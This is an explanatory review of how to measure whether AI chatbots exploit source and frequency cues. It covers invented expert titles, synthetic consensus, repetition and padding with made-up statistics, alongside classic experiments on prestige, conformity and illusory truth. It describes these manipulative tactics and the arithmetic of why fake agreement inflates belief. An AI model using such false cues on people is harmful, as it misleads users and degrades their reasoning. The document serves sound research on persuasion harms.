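# Measuring whether AI persuaders exploit human source and frequency cues

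## What counts as exploiting a source or frequency cue

AI persuasion is the use of an AI system to change what people believe or do. The system is usually a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. Researchers study AI persuasion mostly by letting people talk with a chatbot and checking whether their opinions change. The chatbot may change opinions by offering good arguments, but it may also do so by making a claim look as if experts backed it or most people already agreed. People give weight to such signals, usually sensibly, but software can produce them at almost no cost, whether or not a real expert or majority is behind them. A measured change of opinion therefore does not show whether the arguments or the signals caused it.

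Suppose three groups of readers see the same short message, which says that people with ordinary back pain recover sooner if they keep moving than if they stay in bed, because long rest weakens the muscles that hold up the spine. The first group sees only the message. The second group also sees the signature of a professor of medicine, and the third sees an added line, "Most doctors hold this view." If the second and third groups believe the message more than the first does, the extra belief came from the signature or the added line.

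Argument quality is how strongly a message's reasons and evidence support its conclusion, regardless of who says it or how often. It is the same in all three versions. The signature is a source cue, a signal about the speaker (expertise, prestige, institution, track record) that affects belief apart from the argument. The line about doctors is a frequency cue, a signal about how many people believe a claim (consensus) or how often the listener has met it (familiarity). The line is also partly a source cue, because doctors are experts. A researcher who wanted the effect of consensus alone would have to write "most people" instead.

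A false cue signals expertise, agreement or independence that does not exist. Synthetic consensus is apparent agreement among many voices that one operator or model runs. Information density is the number of checkable factual claims, true or false, in a message or conversation. It is easy to mistake for argument quality, but a message with thirty made-up statistics has high information density and provides no support for its conclusion.

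### Measuring a change of belief

To measure how much the signature changes people's beliefs, a researcher could recruit 3,000 people and randomly assign 1,000 to read each version. Groups that large would be almost evenly matched on age, politics, education and back pain, so any sizeable difference in their beliefs afterwards would come from the version they read. If people chose their own version, those who already trust professors might pick the signed one, and the effect of that trust would be mistaken for the effect of the signature.

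Everyone then rates the claim from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). If the average ratings are 58 for the plain version, 64 for the signed one and 66 for the one about most doctors, the effect size of the signature is 6 points. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide such a difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary around the average. With a standard deviation of 24, the signature's effect is a quarter of a standard deviation.

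*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed politics with language models. Their views moved about 10 points on average relative to a control group. Simon compares this to entering a bar mildly against beer and leaving lukewarm about it. The average may mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that one person in five moved 50 and the rest didn't move.

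Efficacy is how much an AI changes people's beliefs or behaviour compared with a control condition, so its meaning depends on the control. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured efficacy in nine experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, then either talked with the model for at least five exchanges or turned over static information cards, and then rated their belief again. The cards also leaned towards one side. Efficacy here is therefore the effect of a conversation beyond that of slanted reading, and a comparison with people who read nothing could give a different figure.

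Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy because the change in belief may come from both fair arguments and manipulative tactics. They separately measure propensity, which is how often an AI uses a given tactic, whether or not the tactic works. Neither measure gives the share of the belief change that came through a cue.

### Why deference is often reasonable

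Nobody can check most of what they believe. A patient told to keep moving cannot rerun the trials behind that advice, and her doctor probably did not run them either, but relies on the people who did. Taking an expert's word is a way of using evidence that someone else has examined.

Agreement is also evidence if the people who agree reached their views separately, because separate mistakes tend to cancel out. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematics in 1785. If five people are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time. With 101 people, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

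The same idea applies to a single listener. Suppose her prior (her belief before hearing from anyone) is that a claim has a 50% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 1, and that each informant she meets is right 60% of the time. An informant endorses the claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false, so by Bayes' rule each independent endorsement multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Five endorsements multiply her odds by 1.5 to the fifth power, about 7.6. Her odds are then 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 7.6/8.6, or 88%.

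Now suppose that four of the five repeat the first. They would have done so whether the claim was true or false, so their endorsements leave the odds unchanged. Only the first endorsement counts, and its factor of 1.5 justifies a belief of 60%. A persuader who presents all five as independent informants can therefore raise a listener's belief 28 percentage points above the justified level, even if the listener reasons correctly.

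A listener who suspects copying should be much harder to persuade. Five independent informants of this modest accuracy rarely all agree: even when the claim is true, all five endorse it only about 8% of the time. Copies always agree, so unanimity is evidence of copying. If she thinks beforehand that there is a one in ten chance the five are copies, their endorsements justify only about 73% confidence in the claim. If she thinks copying is as likely as independence, they justify about 62%, hardly more than one informant would.

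How much a false consensus can mislead her also depends on her prior. If her prior is 10%, five independent endorsements justify raising it to 46%, but five copies of one endorsement justify only 14%. If her prior is 90%, the figures are 99% and 93%, so a false consensus can add little to the confidence of people who already agree.

Even when nobody is cheating, a real majority can be weak evidence because its members followed one another. Diners who pick the fuller of two restaurants make it look more popular to the next diners. Economists call this an information cascade: each person sensibly follows those who went before, and so adds no information of their own. Likewise, "most doctors" may mean thousands who each weighed the evidence or thousands who read one guideline, and the first group gives stronger support even if the headcount is the same.

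### Using a cue and exploiting it

A persuader exploits a source or frequency cue when the cue shifts a listener's belief further than its real information value justifies. The amount of exploitation is the listener's final belief minus the belief that the true facts about the speaker or the crowd would support. If the expertise or agreement is real and the listener moves about as far as it warrants, the persuader is using the cue but not exploiting it.

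The table applies this to a listener who starts at 50% and takes every cue at face value. Ordinary informants are right 60% of the time, and a real professor is assumed to be right 80% of the time.

| What the listener hears | What is behind it | Justified belief | Belief at face value | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent informants agree | Five independent informants | 88% | 88% | 0 |
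| Five independent informants agree | Five people who draw on three sources | 77% | 88% | 11 |
| Five independent informants agree | One informant and four copies | 60% | 88% | 28 |
| Five independent informants agree | Five who agreed, out of fifty the persuader asked | about 50% | 88% | 38 |
| A professor agrees | A professor | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| A professor agrees | An ordinary informant with an invented title | 60% | 80% | 20 |

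The largest gap occurs when every informant is real and independent. If a persuader asks fifty people about a false claim, about twenty will endorse it anyway. The persuader can therefore always find five endorsers, whether or not the claim is true, so finding them is almost no evidence that it is. Checking that the quoted experts exist and said what is attributed to them would not detect this.

Real listeners do not calculate like the one in the table. Psychologists and students of cultural evolution have described several habits that depart from it:

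- Prestige bias is the tendency to learn from people whom others respect, attend to or copy.
- Conformist bias is the tendency to adopt the majority view more often than its share of the group would predict. If 70% of a group holds a view, someone who copies a random member will adopt it 70% of the time, and a conformist might do so 85% of the time.
- The illusory truth effect is the rise in a statement's perceived truth that comes from having met it before.

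These habits are often useful. Respected people tend to be good at something, and true statements may well circulate more than false ones. But the habits can be exploited even when the cue is true. If a famous physicist really does recommend exercise for back pain, citing that recommendation is accurate but adds very little evidence. Making the same assertion three times provides no more evidence than making it once. A false cue that influences nobody exploits nobody, although it still counts towards the model's propensity.

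This calculation is difficult outside a laboratory because nobody knows the justified belief. There is no agreed figure for how often a professor of medicine is right about back pain, or for how much her colleagues' opinions depend on hers. Experimenters can avoid this problem by building a task in which they set the informants' accuracy and independence. In a political argument, the best they can usually do is show that a false cue changed people's beliefs as much as a true one.

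### Manipulation, and the objection from real experts

The nearest concept in philosophy is manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion into rational and manipulative kinds. Rationally persuasive outputs provide "relevant facts, sound reasons, or other forms of trustworthy evidence". Manipulative outputs exploit cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts) or misrepresent information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Akbulut and colleagues, who build on this work, describe manipulation as circumventing or depreciating a person's capacity to reason.

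El-Sayed and colleagues include both kinds of cue in their catalogue of tactics. They classify fake expertise and false authority as deception, and include the confident tone in which language models state falsehoods, even when the model doesn't invent a title. They classify social conformity pressure as a manipulative strategy. Their examples are a model warning that a user's friends would disapprove, asserting that most of society would oppose a decision, and making statements about what most other people do.

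That last example doesn't require the statements to be false. A chatbot that correctly reports that most doctors recommend exercise for back pain would fit it, and so would a public health leaflet. An obvious objection is that citing a real expert or a real majority is legitimate persuasion, because real expertise and real agreement are evidence. The definition of rational persuasion even allows for them as trustworthy evidence. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice, giving the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same conversation. The statement about doctors is harder to classify than the coach's conversation, because the same sentence could fall on either side of the distinction.

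Philosophers have long had trouble with the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) reviews their attempts to define it. If "bypassing" means that deliberation plays no part, as in the popular picture of subliminal advertising, then guilt trips and peer pressure are not manipulation, because the victim of a guilt trip does deliberate. If it means any non-rational influence, then dressing up for a job interview is manipulation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence. Their definition handles many cases well but excludes most peer pressure, which usually happens openly.

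A false consensus is another problem for the bypassing view, because the trick works through the listener's reasoning. The listener who goes to 88% because of five copies reasoned correctly from a false premise. Moti Gorin's account, which Noggle quotes, allows for this. Gorin holds that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and that it need not bypass or subvert anyone's rationality.

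Noggle's own 1996 account fits false cues even better. It treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. The norm for beliefs is truth, so a false belief such as "these five people judged independently" falls short of it. Supporters of the trickery view disagree about whether the manipulator must consider the belief faulty or whether it must be faulty in fact. The factual version is easier to apply to AI systems because researchers don't first have to settle what, if anything, a language model believes.

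Trickery accounts fit peer pressure less well, because the threatened disapproval may be real. Social psychologists distinguish two reasons people sometimes follow a majority: they take its opinion as evidence, or they want to avoid standing out. Only the first is a response to information. The second may change what people tell an experimenter without changing what they privately believe, which is a reason to collect ratings anonymously.

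Defining exploitation by information value avoids several of these disputes. A researcher does not have to show that the influence was hidden or intended, and a true report of a majority counts as exploitation only to the extent that people overreact to it. But the definition is also narrower. It excludes appeals to guilt and fear, as well as failed attempts at manipulation, which Akbulut and colleagues count as harmful in themselves because they disrespect a person's autonomy.

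European law is narrower still. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only where these materially distort behaviour and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban has been in force since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* exclude "lawful persuasion" from it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left this rule unchanged in July 2026 and added bans on AI-generated child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, which apply from 2 December 2026 according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

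### Two routes to persuasion

Two closely related psychological theories, the elaboration likelihood model and the heuristic-systematic model, hold that people process messages with more or less effort. People who care about the question and have time weigh the arguments, while those who are tired or indifferent rely on shortcuts such as "experts are usually right". *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) applies these theories to chatbots, which can supply reasons and counterarguments for effortful processing, and fluent language and a confident tone as shortcuts. The main difficulty is that the same feature can persuade in either way. Carrillo and colleagues note that emotional language can work as content when people think hard and as a cue when they do not. Similarly, a careful reader may weigh "most doctors"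 as testimony, while a careless one may accept it without thinking. Even facts can work as cues. Simon reports that chatbots persuade better when they include more facts, but a reader who checks none of them may just be taking their number as a sign that the chatbot knows its subject. A researcher therefore has to change one feature, hold the rest of the message fixed, and measure how much belief changes, because reading the message is not enough to tell whether a feature works as a reason or a shortcut.

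## Experiments on deference to experts, prestigious people and majorities

### An expert's name and the strength of the arguments

Psychologists were changing one feature of a message and holding the rest fixed long before chatbots existed. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, played a tape to 145 students at the University of Missouri. A man argued on it that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before they could graduate. Everyone heard the same voice, but the researchers varied three other things:

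- **The source.** Half the students believed that a high-school class had written the report behind the tape. The others believed that it came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, under a Princeton professor.
- **The arguments.** Half heard eight strong arguments, such as evidence that these exams had reversed a fall in test scores at other universities. The others heard eight weak ones, such as the story of a friend of the author who had taken an exam like this and now had a prestigious academic job.
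- **The stakes.** Half read that the change might come the next year, when they would have to sit the exam themselves. The others read that it might come in ten years.

Each of the eight combinations had a group of about eighteen students. The table gives each group's average attitude to the exam in standardised scores, where 1 is roughly one standard deviation. Another eighteen students, who heard no tape, averaged −0.18.

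| | Strong arguments, Commission | Strong arguments, school class | Weak arguments, Commission | Weak arguments, school class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Exam in ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Students who might have to sit the exam hardly reacted to the source. On average, the Commission's name raised their attitude by 0.1, while strong arguments raised it by 1.1. Among students with nothing at stake, the name raised it by 0.7 and strong arguments by 0.3. Weak arguments from the Commission persuaded these students at least as much as strong arguments from the school class.

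The groups were small, and the finding that the name mattered more when the stakes were low is only just statistically significant at the conventional 5% level. The 0.3 for arguments can't be distinguished from zero, but it is too uncertain to show that indifferent people ignore arguments. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann later found the same pattern in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, which replaced the Commission with sports celebrities in magazine advertisements. The celebrities had more influence on readers who had little reason to care about the product. According to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, a 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects broadly confirmed the prediction, although critics still dispute whether the two routes to persuasion are separate processes.

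The Missouri experiment also found that strong arguments made their author seem more qualified, a less famous result that matters more for research on chatbots. Students rated the author's qualifications on a scale from 1 to 11. The Commission's name raised this rating from 5.7 to 6.8, but strong arguments raised it from 4.9 to 7.6, more than twice as much. If people who rate a chatbot as more knowledgeable after a conversation also changed their minds more, researchers cannot conclude that the appearance of knowledge persuaded anyone, because good arguments could have caused both. To isolate the effect of the source cue, they have to assign it before the conversation starts.

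Petty and colleagues chose their strong arguments from a set that had prompted mainly favourable thoughts in an earlier group of students, and their weak ones from a set that had prompted mainly objections. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* criticises this common practice for using people's reactions in place of an independent standard. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, found that the practice confuses how well an argument supports its claim with how attractive the claimed consequence is. For example, "the exam will raise your salary" may please students more than "the exam will raise test scores" even if the evidence for it is worse. The 1.1 points therefore measure the effect of arguments that students like, which may differ from the effect of arguments that support their conclusion.

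In an experiment by Chaiken (1980), people who cared about the issue changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two. Petty and colleagues objected that a listener can notice that there are many arguments without thinking about any of them, so they put eight arguments in each of their two tapes. The same objection applies to information density, because a listener can notice that a message contains a lot of information without thinking about that information.

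### Prestige as a substitute for visible skill

The Missouri students learned from a label who the expert was. Without a label, people can look at whom others respect. Henrich and Gil-White (2001) explain this habit in *The evolution of prestige*. People differ in skill, so learners benefit from copying the most skilled. Learners offer these people attention, praise and favours in return for being allowed to stay close. A newcomer who cannot yet judge skill can then see who receives this deference and begin by copying that person. Prestige in this sense is deference that people give freely, unlike dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it.

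The theory implies that prestige is only as informative as the judgement of the people who conferred it. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019) reviewed field studies of whether prestige follows skill and found mixed results. Among Hadza hunters in Tanzania, a hunter's reputation predicted his aim, how strongly he could pull a bow and his knowledge of animal calls, but not his eyesight. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, the men villagers named as important did not know more about medicinal plants, and most nominations went to people who held formal positions.

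The review also separates cues that people display themselves, such as titles, suits and a confident manner, from the way others behave towards them, which it describes as much harder to fake. That is plausible in a village, where the admirers are neighbours, but less so on the internet, where someone who invents an expert can invent the admirers too.

Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020), in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, tested the theory with a live online quiz. They put 269 people into groups of up to ten and asked them 100 questions with two possible answers each, on geography, art history, languages and the weights of objects. Players had fifteen seconds to answer or to press a button marked "Ask Someone Else" and take another player's answer. A score above 85% earned a $20 bonus. A player's prestige was the number of times others had copied that player during the first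 40 questions, so the researchers did not have to invent any. The quiz had three versions:

- In the prestige version, players who asked for help in the first 40 questions saw one another's scores, and so the most-copied players tended to be good. For the other 60 questions, they could consult either the copy counts or random ID numbers. The statistical model's estimate corresponds to choosing the copy counts about 96% of the time.
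- In the success version, the first part was the same, but players could later consult either the copy counts or the actual scores. They chose the copy counts only about 3% of the time.
- In the control version, players saw only random ID numbers in the first part, so the copy counts carried no information about skill. They could later choose between these counts and the ID numbers.

The theory predicts no preference in the control version. Players in that version chose the uninformative copy counts an estimated 83% of the time, with an 89% interval from roughly 45% to 97%. Brand and colleagues rightly say that this is not strong evidence of a preference, since the interval includes 50%. But it is also poor evidence of indifference, and the best guess is that most players who asked for help looked at a popularity figure they had helped produce by picking numbers at random. Both cues were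 useless, however, so choosing between them did players no harm, and they asked for help on only 9% of the later questions, compared with 13.5% in the prestige version and 15% in the success version.

Better cues did not reliably raise scores, which averaged 69.7% in the prestige version, 69.5% in the success version and 66.9% in the control. One likely reason is that people seldom copied. Of the 225 people who finished, 68 never copied anyone. The three best players all happened to be in the control version, where nobody could see how good they were, so others copied them only two, three and five times.

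In one pilot study, players could consult other players' favourite hobbies instead of their ID numbers, and they did so as often as they consulted the copy counts. The researchers had assumed that hobbies were irrelevant, but gardeners, for example, knew more of the answers, so it is hard to design a cue with no information value. In another pilot, players in Finland guessed hidden patterns. When they had to pay to see who was successful, they relied on prestige as much as when it was the only information they had. People may therefore rely on a cue even when they could check the facts, if checking isn't free.

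### Prestige from another field

*Trusting the experts* (Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan, 2021) used the same quiz with 397 people to measure how much it matters when a source cue comes from the wrong field, as when a famous physicist gives an opinion on back pain. For the first 60 questions, players could see scores on the current topic. For the last 40, they chose between two kinds of information about how often other players had been copied, and different groups were offered different pairs.

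Players strongly preferred counts from the current topic to counts from all topics together, and preferred both to counts from a different topic. But when the only alternative was a random ID number, they chose the count from a different topic about 89% of the time, by the model's estimate. Players in that group asked for help on only 7% of questions, compared with 14% to 20% in the other groups. So people discount fame from another field but still prefer it to no information. This was sensible in the quiz because players who did well on one topic tended to do well on the others.

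The players' preference for specialists was less well founded than it seems. A player's later geography score had a correlation of 0.47 with their early geography score and 0.59 with their early score on all topics (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The all-topic score was perhaps the better predictor because it came from four times as many questions. Even the early art score predicted later geography answers slightly better than the early geography score did. The players had no feedback to teach them this, so they reasonably assumed that geography experts know geography best. A persuader who invents a narrow, relevant title exploits the same assumption.

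Both quizzes define prestige as the number of copiers a player has, which makes it partly a frequency cue. A much-copied player may look skilled or just popular. Egozi and Ram, in *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics*, separate the two in a mathematical model that divides prestige bias into influence, which grows as a person gains copiers, and an indirect preference for success. Only the preference for success responds to information about skill.

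Philosophers have also questioned whether "bias" is the right word. *Rethinking prestige bias* discusses the usual account, on which people have a systematic tendency to copy high-status individuals. If people consult prestige mainly when it is informative, as the quizzes suggest, they could instead be using it as evidence in pursuit of a goal. An experimenter could test the two accounts by giving participants a false prestige cue and telling half of them how the prestige arose. Those who used the cue as evidence should drop it once they learn that it is uninformative, while those with a fixed tendency to copy prestigious people should keep copying them.

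### Experiments in which prestige did not help

In *Prestige does not affect the cultural transmission of novel controversial arguments*, Jiménez and Mesoudi (2020) asked 192 British participants to read two conflicting arguments about whether computer tablets should replace school textbooks. Prestige should matter a great deal here, because few people have firm opinions on the question. Each argument came from a source with high prestige and relevant expertise, high prestige and no relevant expertise, or neither. Participants wrote down what they remembered, and the next person in a chain of four read that version. Neither the prestige nor the relevance of the source reliably affected how much of the argument survived.

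This result contradicts the theory, which predicts that people remember more of what prestigious individuals tell them. It is weaker evidence about persuasion, because a reader can remember an argument and still reject it. A 2019 review by the same researchers had raised this possibility. It describes an experiment in which anti-vaccination messages had no general advantage in transmission, but had a particularly strong influence on vaccination decisions when they came from doctors. The finding about doctors came from an unplanned, exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

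A source's authority can also persuade people without being mentioned when they repeat the claim. *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* reports experiments in which people who had accepted a surprising claim on someone else's authority often failed to cite that authority when passing the claim on.

Other null results concern judgement rather than memory. In a study by Acerbi and Tehrani, which Jiménez and Mesoudi review, people liked quotations no more when they were attributed to a famous person, such as Vincent van Gogh, than when they were attributed to an invented one, such as "Winston Perkins". The best predictor of how much people liked a quotation was how much others had liked it without a name attached. Readers can judge for themselves whether they enjoy a sentence, so a name adds little. Verpooten and Dewitte told some viewers that portraits belonged to the Museum of Modern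 Art in New York. This made little difference to ordinary viewers but raised art experts' ratings. Expertise therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to such cues, perhaps because the museum's approval means most to experts.

Prestige does sometimes affect transmission. In *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues (2021) had speakers with high- or low-prestige regional accents tell a creation story, and the speaker's prestige had a significant effect alongside the content. Together, the experiments give good support to the claim that prestige guides whom people consult when they know little. The claim that a prestigious name makes an argument more memorable or more convincing has much less support, and the Missouri results suggest that it holds mainly for people who are not paying close attention.

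### What counts as conformist bias

The word "conformity" has several meanings. *Conformity in mate choice* distinguishes copying the majority, giving up one's own knowledge because others contradict it, and adopting the most common option disproportionately often. Conformist bias is the last of these. The standard model, from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, is

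p′ = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

Here p is the share of a group that holds a view, and p′ is the share of new learners who adopt it. D is the strength of the bias, from 0 (none) to 1. The factor 2p − 1 is positive when more than half the group holds the view and negative when less than half does, so the bias makes majority views more common and minority views less common. The factor p(1 − p) is zero when everyone agrees.

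If 70% of a group holds a view and D is 0.5, the added share is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.042, so 74.2% of the learners adopt it. If each new group of learners copies the previous one in the same way, the share reaches about 88% after four rounds. With D at 0, it stays at 70%. With D at 1, the formula describes learners who each ask three random people and always side with the majority, which gives 78.4% after one round. If they ask five people instead, the share is 84%.

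If 70% of a group holds a view, people who each copy a random member will adopt that view about 70% of the time. An experiment in which most people join a 70% majority therefore does not demonstrate conformist bias. Researchers have to vary the share of the group that holds the view and check whether the response is S-shaped, with people adopting the view at a rate above its share when that share is more than half, and below its share when it is less than half.

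*Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity* (Claidière, Bowler and Whiten, 2012) reports an experiment at a zoo. Visitors could win a small prize by answering questions on a card, in words or with a drawing, and the researchers controlled what proportion of the cards on display had writing on them. This frequency cue influenced visitors, who were more likely to write when they saw more writing, but they showed no conformist bias, which would be a disproportionate tendency to copy the majority.

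*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review by Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), reports that participants in laboratory studies copied the most common choice disproportionately often, though not all of them did, and less often than would have earned them the most. The arithmetic of independent informants explains why copying the majority more often would have earned more. If seven of ten independent informants who are each right 60% of the time endorse a claim and three reject it, the rejections cancel three endorsements and leave four. For a listener who started at 50%, the odds that the claim is true are then 1.5 to the fourth power, or about 5 to 1, so she should be 84% confident and, if she has to choose, should side with the majority every time.

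Conformist bias is therefore a poor measure of exploitation. A strong response to a majority can be correct, and a proportional one can be too strong if the majority's endorsements are copies of one another. The formula also leaves out the size of the group. It gives the same result for seven people out of ten as for seventy out of a hundred, although seventy independent endorsements against thirty would make the claim almost certain. Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2016) add in *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity* that conformity is beneficial when the same choice is best for the learner and for the people she learns from. For example, a majority of opera lovers is a less useful guide for someone who hates singing than a majority of doctors is for someone asking how to treat back pain.

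*Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* argues that a whole group can produce an S-shaped curve that looks conformist when people are copying experts or the most active members. It also questions whether conformist transmission has strong support at all. *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission* defends inferring conformity from these curves. Experiments on persuasion can largely avoid the dispute by showing each participant a randomly chosen majority of anonymous people and recording individual choices. If the people were not anonymous, participants who seem to follow the majority might be following a few respected names in it.

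*The evolutionary basis of human social learning* (Morgan, Rendell and colleagues, 2012) tested nine predictions about social learning with several computer-based tasks. Participants used other people's answers more when there were more demonstrators and when the demonstrators agreed. They also used them more when the task was hard or they were less confident in their own answer. A persuader would therefore expect a false consensus to work best on difficult questions, where people are also least able to detect a mistake.

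### Asch's line judgements

The psychologist Solomon Asch ran the most famous experiments on majorities in the 1950s. He asked groups of students to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Only one student in each group was a real participant. The others worked for Asch, and on twelve of eighteen rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The real participants went along with them on about 37% of those rounds, although people who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake. About a quarter of the real participants never went along with the group's wrong answer.

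One person giving a wrong answer had almost no effect on participants' answers. Participants erred about 14% of the time when two people gave the wrong answer and about 32% of the time when three did, and larger majorities added little. When one ally gave the right answer, participants erred about a quarter as often as they did without an ally.

Asch's majorities were unanimous, so p in the conformist formula is 1, and the formula predicts that every learner will agree whatever the value of D. The experiment therefore cannot detect conformist bias. The majority also contradicted what participants could see for themselves, whereas a chatbot usually tells people about things they cannot see.

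When Asch let participants write their answers privately while the others spoke aloud, errors fell by about two thirds. Most of those who had gone along with the majority evidently wanted to avoid standing out and had not changed their minds. In interviews, some participants said they had known the right answer. Others had begun to doubt their eyesight, which is closer to the change of belief that a persuasion study tries to measure.

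### Confounds and the designs that remove them

A confound is a second difference between groups that could explain a result equally well. Prestige almost always comes with competence, and often with other things. In a study that Jiménez and Mesoudi review, McGuigan found that five-year-olds copied pointless actions more from their head teacher than from a stranger or a visiting researcher. But a head teacher is also familiar to the children and has power over them. Chudek and colleagues used two strangers, one whom onlookers watched and one whom they ignored, and found that children copied both equally.

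Random assignment can separate the effects of prestige and competence if it covers both. An experimenter would need accurate and inaccurate informants, each with high or low prestige, to measure the effect of prestige at a fixed level of accuracy. The success version of the Exeter group's quiz does not allow this, because good players were also copied often. It shows which cue people chose to look at, but not how much each cue would have influenced them. Atkisson and colleagues came closer in a game about designing arrowheads. They showed players invented figures for how long others had looked at each design, and players used these as much as real scores. However, the scores appeared only in the last part of the game, after players had got used to the invented figures.

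Larger groups usually provide more information, because their members may offer more reasons and are more likely to include an expert. To separate the effect of numbers from that of content, a researcher can vary the number of speakers and the number of arguments independently: one speaker gives one argument, one speaker gives five, five speakers all give the same argument, or five speakers each give a different one. The effect of numbers is how much more persuasive a single argument is when five speakers give it instead of one. Participants must also know whether the speakers judged independently. Because hearing an argument five times makes it familiar, another group of participants should hear it five times from one person.

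Public compliance is easier to remove. Researchers can collect answers privately and anonymously, pay for accuracy where a correct answer exists, and ask again some weeks later, when the social pressure has gone. Some participants will still try to please the experimenter. Petty and colleagues guarded against this by telling students that they were rating recordings for a campus radio station, and that the researchers wanted their opinion of the exam only because it might influence those ratings. In a chatbot study, the belief question should at least appear outside the conversation, where the chatbot cannot respond to the answer.

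The choice of question is the remaining confound. Players in the prestige quizzes saw no arguments that they could weigh against a copy count. The questions had right answers, money depended on them, and they were not political. On a contested issue, people already have opinions and loyalties, and they may not regard the majority as a group whose judgement they share. The Missouri experiment did set arguments against a source cue, but on a campus proposal with little political meaning. The tablet experiment used contested arguments but measured memory.

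A better design would give the same people both quiz questions and political questions, attach a true cue, a false cue or no cue to each, and record their beliefs before and after. If a false consensus moved people ten points on the weight of an object but only one point on immigration, quiz results would be a poor guide to political persuasion.

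## Experiments on repetition and apparent agreement between sources

Someone who hears five people agree also hears the same claim five times, and the repetition alone can raise belief. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino demonstrated this in 1977. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) describes their experiment, in which students rated the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements were repeated in later sessions and others appeared only once. The students gave the repeated statements higher ratings, whether they were true or false.

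In most later experiments, participants first read a list of statements, often while doing an unrelated task such as rating how interesting each one is. They then judge the truth of a second list, which mixes statements from the first list with new ones. The size of the illusory truth effect is the difference between the average truth ratings of the old and new statements.

### Why a familiar claim seems true

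The usual explanation is fluency, the ease with which people process information. A statement is easier to read the second time, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims* adds that people are more sensitive to the feeling of ease than to its cause. Even a bad argument can be as easy to follow as a coherent one if the reader has seen it before. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, cite experiments in which people were more likely to believe statements that rhymed or appeared in an easy-to-read colour. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) note in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* that the effect can reverse once people have come to associate ease with falsehood, so people may have learned from experience to treat ease as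 a sign of truth.

According to a newer explanation, the referential theory, a statement about bed rest and back pain activates what a reader already knows about both, and each repetition strengthens the links between them. The statement then seems true because its parts fit together well in memory. Both explanations predict that a paraphrase should work about as well as an exact repetition, so it is hard to tell them apart using experiments with paraphrases.

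Roggeveen and Johar tested a third explanation, that people remember hearing the claim before, assume it came from somebody else, and count that person as a second source. If so, the effect comes from mistaking repetition for agreement between sources. However, Pillai and Fazio (2024) report in *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One* that varying the sources made no difference in one of Roggeveen and Johar's two studies and had only a limited effect in the other.

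### How large the effect is and what changes it

Ye and colleagues combined 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. On average, repetition raised judged truth by 0.37 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.44. This figure includes a correction for small studies, which tended to report larger effects, probably in part because null results are less likely to be published. The effect varied widely between studies. It was 0.41 for ordinary statements, such as trivia, and 0.17 for news headlines.

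In Pillai and Fazio's first experiment, reading a headline three times raised its average truth rating from 3.64 to 3.84 on a scale from 1 to 6. That is about 0.3 standard deviations but only 4% of the scale's range. The standardised figure looks larger because participants' averages over twelve headlines vary less than their ratings of a single headline would. Repetition and a conversation with a chatbot could therefore have the same standardised effect but shift ratings by very different numbers of points.

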